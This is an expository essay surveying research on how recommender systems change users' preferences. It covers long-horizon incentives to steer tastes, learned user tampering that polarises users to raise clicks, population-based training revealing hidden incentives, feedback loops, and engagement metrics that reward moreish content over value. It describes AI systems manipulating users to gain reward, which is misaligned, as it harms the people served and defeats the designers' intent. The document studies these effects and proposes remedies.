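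Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that a policy π earns in the long run, starting from situation s and state of mind θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) × U_RT over the first h steps, as h → ∞

Let s₀ be the starting situation and s* the situation immediately after the influencing action. Suppose that for some positive number ε there is a policy π for which

r̄(π, s*, θ_B) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_A) > ε

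where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence the person. Then, for a sufficiently long horizon, the real-time reward objective creates an incentive for influence.

If the system can earn more per step in the long run from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, a system that looks far enough ahead does best by changing her. The proof works the same way as the invented example. Changing the person takes a fixed number of steps and loses the system a fixed amount. Afterwards the system earns at least slightly more per step on average, so the total gain eventually exceeds the loss, however large.

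The theorem does not apply to Bob, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone. It would apply if a single video changed him permanently, since the long-run averages would be 100 after the change and 10 without it.

The theorem's conditions matter in practice because real people change back, change in unplanned directions and stop using services they dislike. The horizon may also have to be very long. If the service in the invented example could satisfy the easy taste in 51% of sessions and the demanding one in 50%, changing the viewer would not produce a net gain until the 106th session. A system with a shorter horizon would have no incentive to change the viewer, though short horizons bring problems of their own. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which training may never find.

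The result applies to whichever tastes are easiest to satisfy, even demanding ones. If a service could keep lovers of difficult lectures satisfied more reliably than chess fans, optimising over a long enough horizon would favour turning chess fans into lovers of difficult lectures. Whether satisfaction targets favour shallow or undemanding tastes therefore depends on which tastes services can satisfy most easily, which is an empirical question.

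### A simulation of easy and difficult tastes

Carroll and colleagues (2022) tested whether ordinary training methods find this kind of influence when it is available. They simulated a recommender and its users, representing tastes and content as directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and her taste, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at right angles and −1 for the opposite direction. They call this value engagement, but it is closer to an ideal satisfaction score than to a count of clicks, because it measures how well an item suits the user's taste at that moment.

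The users began with tastes scattered around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. At each step, every user received a feed and chose an item from it. The probability of choosing a given item was proportional to

(share of the item in the feed) × exp(β × value of the item to the user)

The number β determines how consistently users choose what suits them. If β is 0, they pick at random from the feed, and if it is large, they nearly always pick something close to their taste. The researchers made β depend on the user's taste, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°.

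We can calculate from the formula that if a feed contains every kind of content in equal amounts, a user at 80° gets an average value of about 0.45 from each choice, and a user at 270° gets about 0.86. The feed has just as much content for both of them. The user at 270° is easier to satisfy only because she chooses more consistently.

The researchers adapted their rule for how tastes change from a theory of "chosen preferences" that the economist Douglas Bernheim and his co-authors published in 2021. In this theory, people partly choose what to like, and lean toward preferences that will be convenient for them. Someone who moves to a town with no opera and a good football team might decide to follow football. In the simulation, users compare how well the content they expect to see would suit their present taste with how well it would suit a possible new one. They expect future feeds to contain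 more of whatever is most common in the current feed. A recommender can therefore change users' tastes by filling their feeds with one kind of content, which makes a taste for that content look convenient.

The recommender chose among six mixes of content at each step. The researchers used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a myopic version and one that maximised value over a long horizon. They scored the results in three ways. The first score uses users' tastes at each step, as real-time reward does. The second uses their initial tastes. The third uses the tastes they would have developed if the recommender had shown them random content. Each score is a total, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

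| Recommender | Judged by current tastes | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scored 31% higher than the myopic one when judged by users' current tastes. It did this by moving most users far from their initial tastes, toward the easily satisfied region at 270°. Judged by those initial tastes, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. Under the random feed, users drifted mostly toward 80°, almost exactly opposite 270° on the circle, which helps explain why the long-horizon recommender scored worst in the third column. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less strongly, even though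 its training took no account of later steps.

### The penalty and the natural-shift baseline

The researchers trained the recommenders in the last two rows of the table with a different reward. They took an item's value under the user's current taste and added its value under her initial taste and under the taste she would have had with a random feed, weighting all three equally. A recommender can still gain reward by changing people, but it loses points when the changed user chooses things she would have disliked under either of the other two tastes.

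With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's score by initial tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while its score by current tastes fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes the loss as slight, but it is about 30%, and it leaves the penalised system below even the plain myopic one. A company that wanted satisfied customers might consider that a serious loss. The improvements on the other two measures are partly guaranteed, because the researchers trained the system on the same measures they used to judge it. The experiment's contribution is to show how large the trade-off is in this particular world.

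The researchers use the random feed as the baseline for *natural preference shift*, the way a person's preferences would have changed without the system. Ideally, the baseline would show how preferences develop when users can see and consider all the available content for themselves. Nobody can do that, but a random feed at least prevents the recommender from steering users.

But a random feed also shapes people's tastes. If most of a real service's catalogue were celebrity gossip, most of a random feed would be too, and users might come to like gossip "naturally". The simulation avoids this because it contains equal amounts of every kind of content. Even so, users given random feeds drifted toward the peak the researchers had placed at 80°. Natural shifts in this sense are neither free of outside influence nor necessarily good for the person.

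The penalty can also discourage good changes. A recommender that introduced someone to a composer she came to love would be penalised if she had not liked that kind of music before and would not have found it in a random feed. The researchers accept this drawback for the sake of caution. They treat initial tastes and natural shifts as an incomplete list of changes they are willing to trust, and treat any change far from that list as a reason to investigate. They also say that a system shouldn't try to keep people's preferences fixed, which following initial tastes alone would encourage it to do.

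Another problem for a company using the method is that it can observe what users choose but not what they prefer. The researchers therefore tried to infer preferences from choices. They used other recommenders to generate 10,000 histories of ten steps each, trained a model on 7,500 and tested it on the other 2,500. The model learned to estimate each user's preferences and predict how they would change under a new recommender. It did this nearly as well as a calculation that used the true rules of the simulation, although the researchers had to specify how preferences lead to choices.

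The estimates were less reliable for the recommenders that most needed checking. When the researchers trained an unpenalised long-horizon recommender on simulated users from the learned model, its true score by random-feed tastes was −1.83, but the model estimated it at +1.48. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one overall, so a company could have used it to choose between the two. But if the company had examined only the unpenalised recommender, the estimate would have suggested that users were choosing things they would have liked anyway.

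### How much the simulation can prove

One can fairly object that the researchers built the result into the simulation. They placed an easily satisfied taste at 270°, gave users a tendency to adapt to their feeds, and required them to choose something at every step, with no option to leave. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people, and that this may not hold in real settings.

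The objection is right about the size of the effect. The 31% gain depends on numbers that the researchers picked, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a real service. But they did not instruct the system to change anyone's taste. Training used only a score for how well each choice suited the user's current taste, and it produced a policy that raised the score by changing that taste. The simulation therefore supports the claim that if some tastes are much easier to satisfy and a feed can move people toward them, ordinary training can produce a policy that does so. Such a policy was relatively easy to find in the simulation, which had six possible feeds and a single circle of tastes. A real recommender chooses among far more items, for people whose tastes change more slowly and for many reasons besides the feed.

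Existing records from a real service could not settle the matter, for the same reason the chess viewer's log could not. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Two years later, in their paper on DR-MDPs, they still considered whether real long-horizon recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies an open question.

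A direct test could first use the comparison suggested earlier for Step 2 to find out which tastes are easiest to satisfy. The experimenters would then randomly assign users to a long-horizon recommender, a myopic one or a feed with a large random component, and follow them for several months. If the long-horizon group moved toward the easily satisfied tastes faster than the other two, that would be evidence for the pull. The experimenters would also have to track who stopped using the service. Otherwise, if viewers with demanding tastes left, the group's tastes would seem to have become easier to satisfy even if nobody's had changed.

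## How influence arises when nobody intends it

In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated a recommender that moved people toward easily satisfied tastes, although they had trained it only to earn a high score. Some people would call that manipulation, while others would object that a program for adding up scores doesn't count as a manipulator.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation even when one person does it to another. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find four components in the definitions that people have proposed:

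- *Incentive*: changing the person raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: the system changes the person through something we can understand as reasoning or planning toward an objective, and not by accident.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- *Harm*: the change leaves her worse off than she would have been without it.

A system can have intent in this sense without having a mind. Henry Ashton, one of the paper's co-authors, has proposed a definition inspired by criminal law: a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The service that turned a lover of Roman history into a chess fan would probably not meet this definition. It could have shown her other videos, and it benefited from the change,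 but it didn't foresee the change because its ranking model predicted only what she would do next.

Foresight is hard to check, because many learning systems have no separate model of the world that an auditor could read. A more practical test may be to change how people respond to the system and then retrain it. If the retrained system still influences people, but by different means, the influence looks planned.

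Preferences can shift even when one of the four components (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) is missing. A language model can learn manipulative phrasing from novels and web pages, so it can influence people without an incentive to do so. A system that learns by trial and error sometimes acts at random, and may hook someone without intending to. A student who asks a recommender to get her interested in mathematics knows what it is doing, so its influence isn't covert. Changing the default answer on an organ-donor form can greatly increase the number of donors because of people's inertia, and many would consider that increase a benefit.

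Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. When a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. With a feed, it is unclear what she has to know. She may know that an algorithm picks the posts but not how, and the engineers may not know what it has learned about changing people. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a rough sign of manipulation but warn that relying on it sometimes backfires.

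In deliberate steering, someone wants a particular change in people, as when they use a recommender to spread disinformation or make a subscription easy to start and tedious to cancel. An investigator can look for their plans in emails and design documents, but there are no such plans to find when nobody intended the effect. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the law could still attribute an intention to the system, based on its designers' aims or the product's purpose. Alternatively, courts could ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as they do in negligence cases. By that standard, a video company might be responsible for how its service changed a viewer's tastes, even if no engineer cared what those tastes were.

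An unintended change can arise because a system plans for it, because a company or a training procedure selects systems that produce it, or simply because a system and its users influence each other through feedback. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about the others.

### Planning

A recommender with a long horizon can learn that changing a user now will earn more from her later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this *user tampering*. They begin with what such a system can't observe. Two students have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. So what users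 do next depends on opinions that the records don't contain, and the system's recommendations can change those opinions:

recommendation → opinion → later clicks → reward

Engineers intend a different path, in which the system earns a reward when someone clicks a good recommendation. They can't easily remove the other path while keeping this one, because both lead to the same clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between what a system could learn and what it does. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can shift a user's opinions and would gain reward by doing so. The system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions. A commenter in zdgroff's discussion asked whether changes in users help explain the policy or are only a side effect, and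 this definition makes that question precise.

To see whether ordinary training would lead to tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. It trains on five kinds of user, who start with these probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
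|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. The centrist doesn't change, whatever the recommender shows. The recommender has no access to these rules or probabilities, only a count of how many posts from each source it has shown and how many the user has clicked.

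Some arithmetic shows how tampering can increase total clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong-left user only left-wing posts gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing her seven right-wing posts first gets only 0.7 clicks from those seven, but it raises her probability of clicking on left-wing posts to the ceiling. The other 23 posts then get 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. The two plans are level after the thirteenth post, and the second is ahead from then on.

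The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates through trial and error how much reward each action will eventually lead to in each situation. They used a simple version that provably converges on the best policy, so training would find tampering if that was the best policy. With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists the kind of posts they already liked. The same three phases appeared with four kinds of user that were not included in training.

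A recommender that only matched posts to existing opinions would gain little from the middle phase, so the pattern is good evidence of tampering. To apply the definition directly, one could retrain the system with the factor fixed at 1, so that no post could polarise anyone.

The gain from tampering was small. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with a crude rule that recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks to whichever source has the best click rate so far. The crude rule performed about as well. They find this worrying, because training repeatedly settled on polarising users even though a safer policy did nearly as well. It could also be reassuring, since a company in this simulation could give up tampering without losing much. But the crude rule also polarises users a little, because about a third of its random posts come from the side that a partisan opposes.

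The result also depends on the disputed assumption that people become more partisan when they see posts from the other side. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this assumption on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues into social media users, and they describe their version as greatly simplified. If opposing posts made people more moderate, or had no effect, showing them to partisans would only waste recommendations, and the system would presumably learn to avoid them. Like the simulation of easy and difficult tastes, this one shows only that training can produce a system that changes people when there is a simple way to do so. It isn't evidence that real feeds polarise people in this way.

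Researchers have remedies for a related problem, in which a system interferes with its own reward function, but several don't work here. They require that what a person wants has no effect on what the system observes next. A recommender can't meet that condition, because it learns what people like from what they click. Another idea is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original tastes, instead of for her actual clicks. But if she became interested in politics on her own, the system would go on recommending as though she hadn't.

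### Selection

A system that takes no account of the future can still change people if a separate process selects systems by their results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose score depends on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score higher by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. The paper calls any change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes *auto-induced distributional shift*. A recommender may cause some kinds of user to leave, or it may change the interests of those who stay. Such a shift isn't necessarily bad. A collision alarm is meant to make drivers brake, and their braking changes the data it collects afterwards.

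The paper also makes distinctions that the word "incentive" tends to obscure. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learning method, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance would produce it, and *hidden* otherwise. The system *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, if some users are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive the difficult ones away. This incentive stays hidden if the learning method uses only the current error, but it may be revealed if the method compares whole systems after many recommendations. Even then, the system might not pursue it, because learning which recommendations make people leave may be too hard.

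To find out which methods hide incentives, the researchers built "unit tests", problems so simple that a system can be expected to pursue any incentive its training reveals. In one of them, a learner has to predict two random numbers at every step. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero if the learner doesn't influence them. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, called the trigger, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step.

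Suppose each number has a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the trigger raises the expected squared error on that number to about 1.25, but removes the error on the other number from the next step onward, so the total falls to about 1.25.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts predictions a little after each step to reduce the error on that step. It keeps pushing the trigger prediction back toward zero, because the benefit of a higher prediction arrives only later. Learners that used gradient descent alone passed the test. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies the copies' settings. In a large population, a few learners will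 happen to predict more than 0.5 for the trigger. These learners have lower errors than the rest, so the procedure copies them.

Large populations of learners often failed the test, even though the goal was still accurate prediction and each learner still adjusted only to its present error. Adding the copying step was enough to reveal the incentive. Failures were also more common when the intervals between copying steps were shorter, which gave copying more opportunities to shape the population.

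The team then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user visits, and the recommender predicts which article she will click and puts one at the top of the page. Her interest in that type of article then grows a little. Users of her type also become more or less likely to visit again, depending on how much the top article interested her. The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners that started with identical audiences.

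When the procedure copied the most accurate learners every ten steps, accuracy improved faster than under ordinary training. Users' interests also moved further and faster, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

Some of this drift would occur under any recommender, because the simulated people are designed to come to like whatever is at the top. The researchers therefore compared learners that predicted equally well. Population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and at low accuracy it caused less. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive. They also report that the results held as long as the audience started out evenly mixed and its make-up changed faster than individual interests. The finding may therefore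 not carry over to a service whose users stay for years while their tastes change.

The researchers propose *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner accepts a higher error to pull the trigger, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Copying depends on how the learners compare with one another, so pulling the trigger no longer gives a learner an advantage.

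In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level, but in one test the behaviour still appeared as much as 20% of the time with small populations and very short intervals. In the news simulation, context swapping made no noticeable difference to the drift under population-based training, and it hampered learning when there was no copying. The researchers attribute this to differences that develop between copies of the environment. Two copies of the prediction test can differ only in whether one number is random or zero, but in the news simulation one copy might end up with an audience of football fans and another with gardeners. A learner that has adapted to one audience will do badly when it moves to the other.

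Companies also select by results when they compare versions of a recommender in A/B tests. The idea that these tests reveal hidden incentives in the same way as population-based training is so far based on an analogy. Carroll and colleagues say only that repeated retraining and tuning "might" create pressure toward long-term manipulative strategies. Krueger's procedure automatically copied whole learners over and over, whereas a company usually compares a few versions that its engineers have written.

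How well the analogy holds would depend on how long the company's tests run and what happens to the users afterwards. If the company reshuffles users for every new test, those changed by one version soon move to other versions, much as in context swapping. But if users stay with the same version for a year, that version keeps any benefit from changing them.

### Feedback

Tastes can also drift when nothing in the process favours the drift. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a recommender that assumes each user's taste is fixed and tries to learn what it is. They represent tastes and items as lists of numbers, and a user rates an item more highly if it matches her taste, apart from some random noise. After each rating, the recommender updates its estimate of her taste. The probability that it recommends a given item next is proportional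 to

exp(a × estimated match between the item and her taste)

The number a determines how much the recommender *explores*, by trying different items, and how much it *exploits* what it has learned. At a = 0 it recommends at random. When a is very large, it nearly always shows the item it estimates she likes best.

In fact, the user's taste isn't fixed. It moves a small distance toward each item she sees:

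new taste = old taste + β × (item − old taste)

The number β measures how easily she changes. It shrinks over time, because people's early experiences tend to affect their preferences most.

In the long run, the recommender's estimate matches the user's actual taste, even though it relies on the false assumption that her taste is fixed. The estimate matches partly because she has come to like what the system recommends, but an engineer who checked the system's predictions would find nothing wrong.

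Her final taste depends on a. If the recommender picks at random, all users' tastes converge on the average of the catalogue, whatever they liked at first. If it almost always shows its best guess, she comes to prefer that item to all others, and which item it is depends on her initial taste. There is a threshold between these extremes, so a slight increase in exploitation can divide an audience that would otherwise have converged. In an example with three items, users with three different starting tastes end up with the same taste at a = 7 but different tastes at a = 8.

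A user who comes to love what the service shows her will give it higher ratings, so in Krueger and colleagues' terms there is an incentive to change her. But the incentive does not cause the change, because the recommender does not look ahead and nobody selects it for its long-term results. Her taste changes even at a = 0, where the recommender ignores her ratings when it chooses what to show.

Changing how people respond and then retraining the system could help distinguish feedback from planning. If opposing posts made people more moderate, Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender would presumably stop showing such posts to partisans. Lankireddy's recommender would keep choosing items by the same rule, because that rule does not depend on how its recommendations affect people.

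Other models have produced similar results. Lankireddy and colleagues cite a 2019 model by Jiang and others as one of the earliest in which echo chambers and filter bubbles emerge from the loop between a recommender and its user. They also describe a 2021 model of news recommendation by Rossi and others, in which less random recommendations made the algorithm more effective but polarised users' opinions more. In Lankireddy and colleagues' own model with many users, frequent visitors tend to influence the tastes of less frequent ones, because the recommender uses what it learns from one person to make recommendations to others.

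All of this assumes that people's tastes move toward whatever they see. The model leaves out the boredom that repeated exposure can cause and everything that happens to people away from the service. A viewer who got tired of fast chess, or whose friends persuaded her to try gardening videos, would give the recommender different ratings and might escape the loop.

### Would a shorter horizon help?

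If the danger is that a system will plan to change its users, an obvious remedy is to stop it from looking ahead. This is gentler than penalising changes in people's preferences. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing or hiding a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. They usually prefer removing or hiding the incentive, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

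A shorter horizon prevents some kinds of influence. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues explain that a system with a shorter horizon can't learn influence that takes many steps, such as making someone addicted, which no single recommendation can do. Other kinds of influence remain possible but no longer increase the system's reward, the opposite of the situation in their theorem about long horizons.

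But a short horizon can also hide the costs of influence, as their example of clickbait shows. Clickbait is a headline or thumbnail that attracts clicks by promising more than the content delivers. In an illustration with invented numbers, a reader who trusts a news app clicks on 40% of its accurate headlines and 50% of its clickbait. After one clickbait article disillusions her, she clicks on only 10% of accurate headlines and 20% of clickbait.

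A myopic system first shows the reader clickbait, because she has a 50% chance of clicking it and a 40% chance of clicking an accurate headline. After that, her chances fall to 20% for clickbait and 10% for accurate headlines, so the system keeps showing clickbait. Over ten headlines it gets 0.5 + (9 × 0.2) = 2.3 clicks on average, whereas accurate headlines would have got 4. A system that maximised clicks over just two headlines would choose accurate ones, which would get 0.8 clicks on average compared with 0.7 for clickbait. The myopic system has changed the reader's attitude for the worse and lowered its own long-term score.

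Something like this may have happened on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues (2023) think it plausible that clickbait and angry posts spread partly because recommenders learned to rank them higher for the immediate engagement they attract. Supply and demand may also explain some of the spread. Companies have had to add explicit rules to demote such posts, which is consistent with their ranking systems having favoured them.

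According to the 2024 paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon makes slower forms of influence possible, and these may be harder to detect. For instance, a recommender might learn to start people on a very long video series, which they then continue mainly because they have already spent time on it.

Whether a longer horizon helps depends on how the influence affects the score in the long run. Clickbait eventually reduces a service's clicks, so a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. But a viewer who has become a chess fan may watch twice as much for years, so a longer horizon strengthens the incentive to change her. With either horizon, whether she is better off affects the score only if it changes how much she watches.

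Shortening the horizon also does not remove the other causes of influence. Lankireddy's recommender changes people without planning ahead. The learners in Krueger's prediction test were also myopic, but the copying procedure still produced populations that gave up present accuracy for later gains.

Even without such a procedure, a system that should consider only the present step may not do so. In another of Krueger's unit tests, a player chooses at every step whether to cooperate with its future self. A player that cooperates loses half a point immediately and gains one point at the next step. A player that considers only the current step should therefore never cooperate. Yet when the researchers used Q-learning to train 30 players to maximise only their immediate score, 10 learned to cooperate most of the time. The players seldom changed their behaviour, so one that was cooperating had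 usually cooperated on the previous step too and was now receiving the point for that. The training wrongly credited this point to the current move. The researchers had to arrange the starting conditions to get this result, so it doesn't indicate how often the problem would occur in practice.

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise for recommenders that serve several groups at once. The system would use reinforcement learning to serve the interests of groups such as content creators, and a separate model without it to represent users' engagement. No part of the system would then be rewarded for changing users so that they engage more later. But the engagement model could still favour clickbait, because it would not account for the clicks lost when readers become disillusioned.

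## Engagement as a target and the pull toward intensity and novelty

Counting clicks rewards clickbait, and other measures of engagement have a similar weakness. Someone may linger over a stranger's furious post without wanting to see another, or watch a dull video to the end because its title promised a surprise. A measure of time spent counts those minutes the same as minutes spent on a lecture the person was glad to have heard.

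### What attention goes to first

Some material catches people's attention before they decide whether it deserves it. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) cites social psychology research on the outsized effect of negative events and emotions. According to *Morality in the anthropocene*, responses to moral conflict such as compassion for a victim and the urge to punish an offender suited life in small groups, but endless feeds of outrageous content can easily exploit these responses.

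*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) discusses two explanations of how ranking algorithms pick up such biases. One is that people are predisposed to learn from posts that are prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group, so a system optimised for attention will favour those posts. The other is that people's biases are strongest when they act quickly. An algorithm trained on how long someone lingers on each post would then reflect her impulses more than one trained on her considered choices.

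New things also attract attention, but people habituate to them, so a video that was shocking yesterday is less shocking today. A service can respond by showing something stronger or by changing the subject.

The complaint that optimising for engagement pulls people toward intensity can mean several things. Ranking may select the most intense posts from those available. People who write posts and headlines may learn to write more intense ones. Or users may come to need stronger material to feel the same interest. Only the last is a change in what users want, and it has the weakest evidence.

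### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a company that wants its users to be happy but can only see how long they stay. The paper introduces the company's mistake with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she is hoping that he will take it away.

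Each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". System 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen. If it likes an item, the user goes on to the next one without thinking about whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 decides. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it knows that system 1 may keep her there longer than she intends. Four numbers describe a visit:

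- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do with the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants another.
- p is the probability that an item tempts system 1 into continuing. The researchers call this "moreishness".

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. After that it is done, but system 1 carries the user through another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to system 2, and each costs it W. So the expected value of a visit is

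S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and the expected number of items she watches is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, she doesn't visit at all. The company observes T but not S.

For an invented case, let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that the user wants five items and gains one unit of value from each. The company then makes its content more and more moreish while everything else stays the same:

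| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none, because she has quit | 0 |

Engagement doubles while the value to the user falls to zero. At p = 0.9 she would watch 14 items and lose 4 units of value, so she stops coming. To the company, every change seems to improve the service until she suddenly deletes her account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the company varies only moreishness, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with zero value. As long as a visit is still worth something to her, the company can add a little more temptation and she will still come.

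Ten items per visit can also be good for the user. If better content had raised q from 0.8 to 0.9, with no moreishness, the user would have wanted ten items and gained 10 units of value from them. The company can't distinguish this case from the fourth row of the table by looking at session length.

Real content often both tempts and pleases people, so engagement can be a good guide to value up to a point. Suppose that v rises with moreishness, p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. As sessions lengthen from five items to six, the value of a visit rises from 5 to 6. Beyond six items, value falls as engagement grows, and it reaches zero when sessions are about 13.6 items long.

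The most engaging content may not be the most valuable, either because it is moreish or because it takes longer to give people what they came for. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit and adaptation to future work. People's tastes never change in their model, so it doesn't show that engagement targets change what anyone wants. But it does support Step 2 of the general argument, that some preferences yield a higher score than others. Suppose lectures have p = 0 for the viewer who liked Roman history, and fast chess has p = 0.75 but is otherwise the same. Turning her into a chess fan raises her viewing from five items to eight and lowers the value of each visit from 5 to 2. She may therefore watch more and regret it under an engagement target, whereas a viewer converted under a satisfaction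 target would at least be satisfied.

That conclusion depends on treating system 2's judgement as the one that counts, as Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly do. Someone who thinks unguarded moments reveal what people really want could see the extra chess as an improvement on Roman history.

### Thumbnails, autoplay and short video

How a service presents its content also affects how moreish it is. In an extension of the model, the user picks her next video from a page of thumbnails. Having to choose interrupts system 1, but each extra thumbnail is another chance for something to appeal to it. If each has a 10% chance, the probability that at least one of six does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. More thumbnails also give system 2 better options, so the best number for the user isn't obvious. In the researchers' calculations, the number that maximised engagement was usually higher than the number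 that maximised value, although they found an exception.

Autoplay removes the interruption between videos, so a feed of short clips gives system 2 few occasions to take over. The feed also collects a lot of data, because someone who watches thirty-second clips for an hour gives the recommender 120 reactions to learn from, compared with one from someone who watches an hour-long lecture. According to reporting from December 2021 that Milli and colleagues cite, TikTok's ranking predicted how long users would watch each video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

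A feed like this can offer something new every half minute, but people may have liked variety all along and had no convenient way to get it before. Kleinberg and colleagues' model can't settle whether the feed gives people a taste for novelty, because it draws every item from the same mix of content and the user's interest in that mix doesn't depend on what she watched last week.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

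There is better evidence, especially from Twitter, that ranking selects intense content. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes an early analysis in which each word with both moral and emotional meaning raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. Attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. Studies of this kind also can't separate the algorithm's effect from users' own choices, because someone who follows angry people will see angry posts however the site ranks them.

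Milli and colleagues designed their audit to separate the two. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, some of whom took part more than once, and collected 1,730 sets of answers. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants answered questions about all these tweets, mixed together in random order. Because both feeds depend on whom a person follows, differences between them mostly reflect the ranking.

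Tweets in the algorithm's feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and somewhat more sadness and anxiety, but not detectably more happiness. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers reported feeling angrier after reading the algorithm's selections, by 0.27 standard deviations, but also slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. They felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and a little better about their own side.

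The percentages for political tweets make the size of these effects easier to judge:

| Share of political tweets | Chronological feed | Algorithm's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | 52% | 62% |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | 37% | 44% |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | 60% | 56% |
| Reader doesn't want to see tweets like this | 16% | 22% |

The algorithm added to a good deal of anger that was already there. Readers still wanted most of the political tweets it selected, though a smaller share than in the chronological feed. For tweets of all kinds, they wanted slightly more of the algorithm's selections (65%) than of the chronological ones (63%).

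In the audit, the algorithm showed people political tweets from both sides. Among the political tweets that left-leaning users saw, it doubled the share from the right, from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning users, the share from the left was 21% in both feeds. The algorithm also didn't favour novelty in the sense of recent news. Its median tweet was about 15 hours old, compared with an hour and a half in the chronological feed, although a feed that shows the latest tweets first will always have newer tweets.

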